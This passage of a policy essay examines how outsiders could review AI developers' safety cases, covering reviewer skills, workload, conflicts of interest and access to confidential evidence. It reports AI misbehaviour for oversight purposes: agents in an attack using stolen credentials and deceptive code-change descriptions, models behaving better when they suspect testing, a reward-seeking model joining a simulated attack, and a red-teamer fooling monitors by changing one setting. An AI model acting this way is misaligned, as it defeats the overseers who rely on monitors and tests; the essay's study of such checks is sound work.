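| Safety argument | Does the evidence support the conclusion? | Rarely | No | Yes among safety engineers, less often among AI evaluators | Yes in nuclear and aviation regulators, less often in AI bodies |
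| How the organisation works in practice | Do staff use the agent as the case describes? | They know it first-hand but seldom study it | Partly, through internal audit | Only with long access | Yes, in regulators with resident inspectors |

### What each specialist can miss

Suppose the tests found that the agent attempts something harmful in one session out of 1,000, and that the monitor catches 99% of the bad actions testers planted. The safety case's author multiplies the attempt rate by the monitor's 1% miss rate and concludes that a harmful action gets through once in 100,000 sessions. A competent model tester could rerun both tests, get the same results and approve the case.

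But the multiplication works only if the monitor is as good at catching the agent's own harmful actions as it is at catching planted ones. An agent might choose to act mainly where the monitor is weak. If the monitor caught only half of those actions, one would get through every 2,000 sessions, 50 times the calculated rate.

Feakins and colleagues, who write from the tradition of safety engineering, find gaps like this in AI researchers' work. In one argument they criticise, researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute cite evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but don't explain why that evidence is enough.

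A safety engineer would probably question the multiplication but might accept the figure of one in 1,000 as a plain measurement. Unlike a valve, though, a model might behave better because someone is testing it. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of OpenAI's o3 model in which signs that the model suspected an evaluation rose from 2% to over 20% during one part of its training. The paper also describes Hacker-Opus, a reward-seeking Anthropic model that showed a strong tendency to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack, even though Anthropic's automated alignment tests didn't detect severe misalignment. An engineer who read only those test results would have had little reason to doubt them.

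Security specialists can make mistakes too. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so the activity would probably escape monitoring. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

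Judging these monitors takes some knowledge of how models reason. METR says the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. It thought a model would find the same attack very hard, because monitors can read the chain of thought that current models need for hard tasks. Someone who knew only about security might miss this and conclude that the monitors were close to useless.

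AI specialists are perhaps most likely to neglect the study of the organisation. Feakins and colleagues criticise Hilton and colleagues' work on AI safety cases for implying that arguments about an organisation's culture and training matter only for less capable systems. They argue that the more capable a system is, the more it needs a safe organisation around it. This seems right for the coding agent, whose monitor is of little use if the team receiving its alerts has stopped reading them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators sit in on meetings to see whether decisions follow the written process, though they warn that staff may censor themselves in front of an evaluator.

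### How long reviews have taken

Barrett and colleagues give the clearest figures for a full review. Six people each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case, or roughly four person-months in total. This produced one round of comments on a public document, and the reviewers had no confidential evidence to check.

The team spent some of this effort on work the developer could have supplied, such as describing the system and the routes to harm. The team notes that, with closer contact, it could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A well-prepared case should therefore take less effort to review.

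The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows that a review can take much longer than planned once it begins. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but stayed for six. OpenAI invited them back once to clear up questions about how it had put the data together, and again to give them a more complete set of records. They spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and used about $400,000 of free AI credits, mostly because the agents had written more than any person could read.

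These figures don't apply directly to safety case reviews, because an incident investigation is a different task, but they suggest that a reviewer with full access will often discover partway through that the evidence is incomplete. Larger questions take even longer. In November 2026, Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra as saying that some of her colleagues had spent "the last few months" studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work.

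Evaluators often get much less time than this. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra in five business days and got four. According to a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its evaluation, which is probably the best an evaluator can do in four days, but reviewers of a whole safety case can't reach a conclusion if they skip part of the argument.

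### A rough estimate of the workload

Suppose five developers each update a safety case four times a year, every update needs two rounds of review, and each round takes four person-months, as Barrett's did. The reviews would take 5 × 4 × 2 × 4 = 160 person-months a year, or about 13 people working full-time.

Several things could raise this number. If checking confidential evidence doubled the work in each round, the total would be about 27 people. If developers updated their cases every month, because their internal models change so often, it would be 40. A developer might also use several high-capability models at once, each with its own case.

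Other things could lower the number of reviewers needed. A second round should mostly cover what the author has changed, and if it took half as long as the first, ten people would be enough. Reviewers who stayed with one company could reuse their description of its systems. Charnock and colleagues also report that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, suggested developers could start by running evaluators' tests on partly trained models themselves. This would save evaluators time, but they would have to trust the developer to run the tests properly.

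The real number is probably above 13, because full access is likely to add more work than familiarity saves. Thirteen people is also fewer than three per developer, too few to cover five skills. Reviewers would have to share specialists between companies or hire more people than the hours alone require.

Speed is a separate problem. Six people working full-time could finish a round the size of Barrett's in about three weeks, so two rounds would take about six weeks, plus the developer's time to reply. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks when the company announced it.

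### How many reviewers there are

The field is small, so thirteen reviewers is more than it may sound. Andrew Freedman, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI companies, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Some, such as SecureBio, specialise in a single danger.

METR has the most published experience of this work. It had around 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*, which relays reporting by Business Insider. Thirteen full-time reviewers would be more than a third of its staff, and METR also does research, tests models before release and investigates incidents.

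Money is less of a constraint, at least for METR. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Paying thirteen reviewers would cost about $6.5 million a year even if they all earned METR's highest advertised salary. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) gives a similar figure, around $5 million, for the amount that each of its main lines of work, including risk assessment, could use in 2026. AI credits could cost more than people. If each of the 40 rounds in the estimate used as many credits as the OpenAI investigation did, they would cost $16 million in total, though most rounds should need far fewer.

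METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that the shortage was of talent rather than money. METR reported in June that it had hired researchers from leading PhD programmes and converted some contractors to employees. But even with enough money, it takes time for people to both study advanced models closely and learn to review arguments about them.

Britain has promised the AI Security Institute another £120 million, and a draft US bill from June 2026 would have given the Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). The British institute, the EU AI Office and Apollo Research all have other work to do, so their total headcounts would overstate the supply of reviewers.

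Adding these bodies together would also count some people twice. METR receives funding from the British institute and has a contract to advise the EU AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Founders Pledge claims that the AI Office lacks the capacity to enforce its own safety standards. The charity had a reason to stress the problem, because it was raising money for nonprofits to fill that gap, but the METR contract suggests that the Office needs outside help with some of its most technical work.

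Even a body with plenty of expertise may not get to use it, and hiring more testers won't always help. The British institute's experts found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), the institute wasn't able to test the final version properly.

### How far AI tools can help

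The obvious way to help a small number of reviewers do more is to give them AI tools. The OpenAI investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They say a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI.

The investigators also call their AI agents "often-unreliable". One agent missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of records. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings.

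The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had a second AI agent review the episode, it suggested that the first summary might have been too harsh, because the other attacking agents had approved the change.

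These tools ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign of deception in its analysis but couldn't rule it out. Reviewers could reduce the risk by also using a model from another developer, if the company would let a competitor's model read its records. They could also plant known problems in the records and count how many the tools find.

Checking the tools' results by hand is difficult. If a reviewer reads 300 randomly chosen records that the tools called harmless and finds nothing wrong, she can be 95% confident that the tools missed a problem in no more than about 1% of such records. But most of the agents' records were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is about three-quarters of an English word). A record of one million tokens would take around 50 hours to read, so 300 of them would take one person about eight years. Reading short extracts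 is more practical, but it could miss harm that is visible only across many steps.

AI help therefore seems most useful where a person can check the answer quickly. A tool could search all of the coding agent's deployment records, find the version mismatch and point to the two conflicting lines, which a reviewer could confirm in a minute.

For now, AI tools will probably save reviewers more time on checking evidence than on judging the argument. In November 2026 METR published new tests of public models on work relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at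 scoring philosophical arguments, which is fairly close to what an adequacy reviewer does. AI tools could soon become more helpful with reasoning, since models have been improving fast even where they are weak.

### Mixed panels and people from developers

A panel can combine skills that no single reviewer has. Barrett's group of six included people who knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation. Some of them had never worked on a safety case before, which suggests that good technical people can learn the method within months, at least alongside colleagues who already know it.

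How the panel divides the work matters as much as who is on it. If the model tester reads only the tests and the safety engineer reads only the argument, nobody may ask whether the monitor's 99% result applies to the agent's own behavior. The two should examine each important step together, with the tester explaining what the result measured and the engineer asking what it must show for the argument to hold.

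The quickest way to get reviewers who understand a developer's systems is to hire them from a developer. Barnes previously worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. A former employee might know which settings control the monitor, or which team tends to skip a check, and would save colleagues weeks of learning. Robin Bloomfield, a safety engineer who worked on the Google DeepMind review, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have encountered the people they assess. But such hires bring old loyalties and friendships, and their inside knowledge goes out of date as the company changes its tools.

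AI companies are also hiring economists and philosophers who might otherwise have criticised them from outside, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*. US professors in those fields and in political science earn a median of $80,000 to $124,000, while an entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times as much. Transformer adds that access to the companies' work may attract them even more than the money.

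Charnock and colleagues suggest cooling-off periods before evaluators can join a competitor of the company they have assessed. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. A similar rule would protect companies' secrets, but it might also put off some of the few people who can do the job. Reviewing organisations could offset this by paying people during the waiting period, which METR, at least, could probably afford.

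## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

A reviewer has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose from their verdict, whatever the merits of the safety case. Suppose an outside reviewer finds the version mismatch in the coding-agent case. Reporting it might force the developer to take the agent away from 3,000 employees for several weeks. Even if nobody offers a bribe, the reviewer could start to doubt that the mismatch is important.

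### How conflicts arise

Payment is the most obvious way a developer can influence a reviewer, since a developer that pays for a review can cut its budget or end it early. The hope of repeat work probably matters more, because the two sides have usually agreed on the current fee before the reviewer finds anything. A reviewer known for being difficult may not get another contract from that developer or its competitors.

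A reviewer can earn more from other work for the developer than from the review. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed in 2001. In 2002 Congress restricted the other services that auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

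Reviewers may also own shares in the developer, as its employees often do, or hope to work there later. An evaluation firm's owners could hope the developer will buy the firm.

Friendship and shared beliefs are harder to detect. A reviewer who thinks the developer is more responsible than its competitors may not want to embarrass it. A reviewer who thinks the whole industry is reckless may instead treat every flaw as fatal, and donors who agree may reward that.

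Finally, reviewers depend on the developer for access to its models, logs and staff. This affects reviewers who take no money at all.

METR, for example, says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But in a disclosure quoted by NPR, it acknowledges that this free use and its work with unreleased models encourage "a cordial relationship with AI companies". METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and some people on the project in question had close personal relationships with such staff. It recently adopted a conflict of interest policy under which it weighs the skills a project needs against potential bias.

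There is some evidence that access affects what unpaid reviewers write. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood Research said that concern about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their report on the Hugging Face attack. They stood by their findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. Their concern is reasonable, because a very harsh report might mean that nobody outside the company investigates the next incident. But a reviewer who reasons this way is still softening a report for a reason unrelated to the facts.

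### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that these arrangements change what reviewers report comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had been required to send the regulator a yearly audit from a firm that they chose and paid. The regulator considered these reports too unreliable to use, even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could disqualify auditors who filed inaccurate reports. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000, so some auditors had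 presumably skipped measurements.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers randomly chose which audit firm each plant had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which covered the cost of the work and a modest profit.
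- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the audit. The paper calls these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

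Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. Back-checks at the same plants found that 59% were over the limit. Across all the pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false reading, though roughly one reading in 20 was still false. The improvement can't be explained by more honest audit firms joining the new system. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems at once, and Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more pollution at the plants they audited under the new rules.

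Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The reduction was mostly in water pollution, with no clear change in air pollution. The size of the reduction is less certain than the effect on reporting, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

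Almost all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because of how the regulator enforced the limits. It seldom took severe action against plants slightly over a limit, but when a reading was more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time. Plants responded to more honest reports mainly where their managers expected the regulator to act on them. A truthful review of the coding agent might similarly achieve little if nobody can stop the agent.

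The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped in the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because auditors could pocket a higher fee if nobody checked their work, and a reputation for leniency would still be valuable if plants could choose their auditors. The old system already limited auditors to three years at the same plant, so rotation alone was not enough.

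### How much of this applies to AI?

A central pool and an adequate fee would be easy to copy, but random assignment would be harder because few AI evaluators could review a whole safety case. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. A draw for the coding-agent case might have three or four candidates, and perhaps none after excluding those with conflicts of interest. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where reviewers need a lot of time to learn about the client, as they would here.

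In a back-check, a second reviewer can establish which version of the model the developer tested, or repeat a test, much as the engineers measured the same chimney again. But two honest and competent reviewers could disagree about whether the agent would behave as well in real work as in tests, and if their pay depended on agreeing, they would learn to guess each other's opinions. Reviewers' pay should therefore depend on accuracy only for facts that someone can check.

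An AI developer also controls more of the evidence than a textile plant does. Auditors in Gujarat could measure chimney emissions directly, but an AI reviewer often has to ask the developer for the logs.

The gains would probably be smaller for AI too. Many of Gujarat's auditors seem to have invented numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators have done anything similar. METR found serious weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning in reviews that Anthropic could have vetoed. An AI reviewer is more likely to ask an easier question or describe a flaw more gently than to invent results. Such leniency would be harder to detect than a made-up pollution reading, so the lack of recorded cases isn't very reassuring.

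### Anthropic and Accenture

In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is leading the work, and Anthropic will pay for it directly, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The companies were already business partners. In December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture to help large companies adopt its Claude models, and said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The following month, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, which had about 400 staff. Under the deal, Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer (Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK's Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026)).

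Anthropic chose and pays the reviewer, Faculty, and has other business with Faculty's parent company, Accenture. If Faculty reported that a Claude coding agent was too dangerous for Anthropic's own staff to use, Accenture's consultants might find similar agents harder to sell.

The best defence of the arrangement is that Accenture is large enough to afford losing Anthropic as a client, whereas a small nonprofit might struggle without access to Anthropic's models. But Enron was also a small part of Andersen's worldwide revenue, and its fees mattered far more to the Houston partners who ran the audit than to the firm as a whole. It would therefore help to know whether the pay of anyone supervising Faculty's work depends on the partnership with Anthropic.

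When NPR asked about the other business relationship, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases that didn't address the potential conflict. Warner told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports, which makes independence and transparency "critical". Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards for evaluators' funding, access or reporting. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money.

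Faculty may still do the work well, and paying a firm that was ready to start could have been the quickest way to get a reviewer inside the company. But anyone reading a favourable report would have good reason to want a second opinion from someone without these ties.

### The evaluators' own conditions

In September, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for this kind of work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation. It also says embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, a condition Accenture appears to fail. As Tom's Guide describes it, the rule concerns *other* business, so it might still let a developer pay for the assessment itself.

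The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, publishes a more detailed standard called AEF-1, which several evaluators have adopted voluntarily. It includes questions about evaluation conditions and conflicts of interest. SecureBio was following this standard when it disclosed that it got four days to test Astra, which suggests that the standard can bring out uncomfortable facts. But evaluators wrote these rules for themselves, and they have an interest in conditions that keep large consulting firms out of the market. That doesn't make the rule on other business wrong, and Congress imposed a similar one on accountants after Enron.

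### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. It chose all four and agreed separate terms with each. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't let the company dictate different terms to different assessors. Mother Jones discloses its own conflict of interest, which is that its parent company has sued OpenAI.

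*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by the nonprofit research lab Transluce, sets out unusually clear terms. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests. They accept no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides whether to grant any further access the team requests. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee.

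OpenAI and Transluce also intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but they haven't settled the details. Transluce has no fee to lose, but it could lose the next assessment if OpenAI dislikes this one. The right to appeal to the committee helps a little, since its members don't run the tests under review, although they belong to OpenAI's parent organisation.

Apollo Research has a different kind of tie to OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the pilot builds on earlier joint work with the company, including stress tests of training methods meant to prevent scheming. Six Apollo staff will now spend four months assessing, among other things, whether OpenAI's training encourages models to subvert their controls. Their experience of the company's methods should make them faster and better at this, but they may find it awkward to criticise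 people they have published research with.

The possibility of a sale can create a conflict of interest, as with Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined because it thought it could be more valuable without being acquired. Turning down that much money is some evidence of independence, but OpenAI could make another offer. OpenAI's researchers are also the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

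OpenAI has replied to its critics that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the company's protocols. OpenAI also says it will keep working with several third parties to bring in different expertise (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

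Using several assessors makes it harder for OpenAI to rely on one friendly organisation. But each of the four has a different task, so if one makes a mistake, the others probably won't catch it.

Reuters reports that AI companies and evaluators have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make evaluators more dependent on the company they review, because an evaluator with only one client has much more to lose by upsetting it.

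### Which remedies would help?

No single remedy closes every channel.

| Remedy | What it closes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled or levy funding | Payment by the developer under review | Dependence on access, other business, future jobs, friendship; hope of repeat work if the developer still chooses |
| Assignment by a third party | Hope that leniency will win the next contract | Dependence on access, future jobs, friendship; other business and equity unless the third party screens for them |
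| Fixed terms | Fear of early dismissal, and hope of renewal if the term can't be renewed | Dependence on access, other business, equity, future jobs |
| Cooling-off periods | A quick move to a job at the developer | Jobs after the period ends, and every other channel |
| Disclosure | None, though readers can allow for the conflict | Every channel |
| A second reviewer who rechecks a sample | None completely, but false facts become riskier to report | Biases that both reviewers share, and questions of judgment |

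Pooled funding would cost developers very little. Even at METR's highest advertised salary, the thirteen reviewers in the earlier estimate would cost five developers $1.3 million each a year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would convene the founding members and provide the first money. But the companies that jointly control the fund could still withhold money from a strict reviewer. A compulsory levy, with someone outside the industry distributing the money, would be safer. Donations also free reviewers from relying on developers' money, as they do for METR, but donors have their own opinions and can change their minds.

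The third party that distributes the money could also assign the reviewers. Developers would reasonably object that they can't let just anyone see their most sensitive systems. They could be allowed to challenge a candidate on stated grounds such as security, with the third party making the final decision. Anthropic has moved slightly in this direction by letting its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the reviewers of its risk reports, but management still proposes them.

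Fixed terms involve the same trade-off between familiarity and capture as rotating resident inspectors. A non-renewable term of two or three years might be a fair compromise. American accountants have avoided fixed terms. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation of auditors when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress didn't adopt it.

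Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period that covers jobs with the assessed company's competitors. To protect the review, it would also have to cover jobs at the assessed company itself.

Disclosure takes little effort and should be the minimum. Without METR's own disclosures, outsiders would know much less about its ties to AI companies. But readers usually can't tell from a disclosure how much a friendship or a joint business affected the result.

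Rechecking a sample of reviews seems the most useful addition to what companies do now. Repeating 20% of the rounds in the earlier estimate would take 32 person-months a year, or fewer than three people working full-time, and checking only the facts would take less. The first reviewer shouldn't know in advance which rounds a second reviewer will repeat. The second reviewer should come from a different organisation with different funding, such as a government testing institute, because two reviewers from the same circle might overlook the same things.

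All these remedies leave the developer in control of access. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power", and that changing this would take laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they should be. If reviewers had a legal right to see the evidence, one who reported the version mismatch couldn't lose access for doing so. The law would also need to settle who chooses the reviewer. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require compliance audits, but developers would still hire the auditors, as plants did in Gujarat before the experiment.

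## How can outsiders see confidential internal evidence?

A law could give reviewers the right to see a developer's evidence, but it would also have to deal with the risk of leaks. Some of the evidence behind a safety case for internal use could help a thief or a hostile government, so developers have good reason to protect it. They also have an incentive to withhold the evidence that would only embarrass them.

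### What a leak could cost

The coding-agent case draws on six kinds of evidence that outsiders can't normally see.

| Evidence | What it tells a reviewer | What a leak could cost |
|---|---|---|
| The unreleased model | Whether it behaves as the case claims | A thief who had the weights could run it without safeguards |
| Training records | Whether training rewarded bad behavior | Competitors could copy expensive methods |
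| Logs of agents at work | What the agent did in real use, and which version did it | Private code, research plans and personal data |
| Security settings | Whether the permissions and monitor would hold | An attacker would know where to start |
| Incident reports | What has gone wrong and how staff responded | Details of unfixed weaknesses, lawsuits and bad publicity |
| Staff knowledge | What people do that nobody wrote down | Know-how that rivals could use, and perhaps the employee's job |

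A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't have it. A security secret would help someone attack the company or get around its controls. Embarrassing information only makes the company look careless or dishonest.

One finding can contain several kinds of sensitive information. The changes in training between the two versions of the coding agent may be a trade secret, and the agent's exact permissions are a security secret. The fact that the developer tested one version while its staff used another is merely embarrassing, and a reviewer can publish it without the rest.

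However, someone with knowledge of the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. For example, METR's doubts about how closely Claude Opus 4.6 resembled its predecessor depended on confidential details of its training.

Security secrets tend to become less sensitive over time. Describing a hole in a developer's monitoring does much less harm once the developer has fixed it, so delaying disclosure often protects the company as well as permanently redacting the description would.

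### Five ways to get closer

A public summary reveals the least evidence to outsiders. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to test the system that monitors its agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. A summary of the coding-agent case might truthfully state that the agent rarely misbehaved in tests, but this wouldn't help anyone find the version mismatch.

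A redacted report gives the argument and much of the evidence but leaves out the sensitive passages. Readers can test the reasoning, as Barrett and colleagues did with Google DeepMind's published paper, but they have to guess what those passages contain.

A reviewer who signs a contract can read the unredacted report, but still sees only what the author chose to write down. If the author never noticed a version mismatch, for example, it won't be in the full report.

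Interviews and questionnaires let the reviewer choose the topics. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR sent four companies a detailed questionnaire about their models, internal use and monitoring. Charnock and colleagues note that the answers contained information missing from public documents. A reviewer who asked which version staff were using that day might discover the mismatch, if the person answering knew and was candid.

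In an embedded assessment, reviewers can look up answers themselves. Charnock and colleagues define such an assessment as one where reviewers have access comparable to that of employees who do similar risk work, usually from inside the company's offices. The access covers infrastructure, staff and documents, and they expect most assessments to need all three so that reviewers can check one against another. For example, a reviewer could read in the safety case that the agent runs the tested version, hear the same from a manager, and then find a different version in the deployment records.

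Most outside testing has used none of this internal evidence. Evaluators typically send questions to a model over the internet, often shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. This conclusion seems right, though Apollo has an interest in it because it wants to be an embedded evaluator.

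Even reviewers with good access may not get a complete record. When METR and Redwood investigated the Hugging Face attack, they estimated that about 10% of the agents' activity was missing from the transcripts, and they found signs of falsified entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. These gaps could have arisen without anyone at OpenAI hiding anything.

### When does a redaction mislead?

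A redaction is material if it affects what a reader can conclude. Suppose the developer publishes the coding-agent case without the exact share of planted actions that the monitor caught, but states that it was above 95%. If the argument works at 95%, the omission is immaterial. If the developer instead deletes the version numbers, readers will assume the tests covered the model in use, and the published case becomes misleading even though every remaining sentence is true.

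A reviewer who has read the full text can warn readers about this without revealing the secret. METR reviewed an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, and its review covers both the argument and the redactions planned for the public version. For the coding agent, such a reviewer could write that one deletion removes a fact about the tests, and that readers shouldn't treat the results as evidence about the current model. The warning should protect the confidential details, but not the company's reputation.

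Reviewers need permission to tell readers about redactions, and the rules have varied a lot. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the scope and terms, but METR and Redwood could describe how significant the redactions were. They also told readers that they had changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR warned that it had removed some supporting context without marking each removal.

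The terms for the summer test of OpenAI's monitoring were worse, because OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the public summary and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so. Readers therefore can't tell whether anything important is missing. METR and Redwood said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Charnock and colleagues propose a narrow right to redact. The developer could remove sensitive information but not findings that are merely embarrassing, and the evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material. The rule is sensible, but "sensitive" is a broad term, and a company could describe almost any failure of its monitor as a security matter. The rule would be much harder to misuse if someone outside the company could read the redacted and unredacted versions and settle disputes.

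### Letting people in without letting secrets out

Bringing evaluators into the building can be safer than giving them remote access. A remote evaluator needs login details that a hacker could steal, and some kinds of remote access could expose the model's weights. On site, the developer can provide the computers and control what leaves the building. In the summer test at OpenAI, company staff accompanied the evaluators, who worked on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises".

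Other industries have long given outsiders controlled access to confidential information. Charnock and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts for one side read the other side's source code on a secured computer and can't take copies away. Companies considering a merger put their most sensitive information in a "clean room" and log every visit.

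Outsiders can also review a random sample of the confidential evidence. A company's training environments, the tasks on which a model practises, are most valuable to a competitor as a large collection. An evaluator who inspects 50 chosen at random could find out whether training tends to reward cheating without learning how to reproduce the whole collection.

These safeguards can also hinder the review. An employee may say less about a broken monitoring system when a colleague from the legal department is in the room. If evaluators use company laptops, management may be able to see which leads they are following. It would help to send the logs of evaluators' activity to a security team and keep them from the managers whose work is under review.

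A visit of fixed length is easy to plan but may end just as the evaluators find something interesting. An assessment could instead run until they had answered an agreed list of questions, up to a maximum length. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence, with a detailed public report at least every three months and a closer investigation after any serious incident. Failing that, they would accept regular visits.

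The summer test is a good argument for keeping evaluators on site. It covered OpenAI's monitoring system as it existed on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system while the evaluators worked. By the time CNA reported the results on 22 October, OpenAI had told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards. They hadn't verified this, which an evaluator still on site could have done.

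Inspectors of nuclear sites and restaurant kitchens sometimes arrive unannounced so that staff have no time to prepare. Even if an AI developer has to vet visitors and set up their devices first, it could do this in advance for a standing team and let the team choose the day.

### The September pledges and the fight over publication

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. According to Charnock and colleagues, the evaluators would have desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, ongoing access, and permissions comparable to those of its internal risk-assessment staff. Anthropic could redact information that was security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but it couldn't redact a finding just because it was unfavourable.

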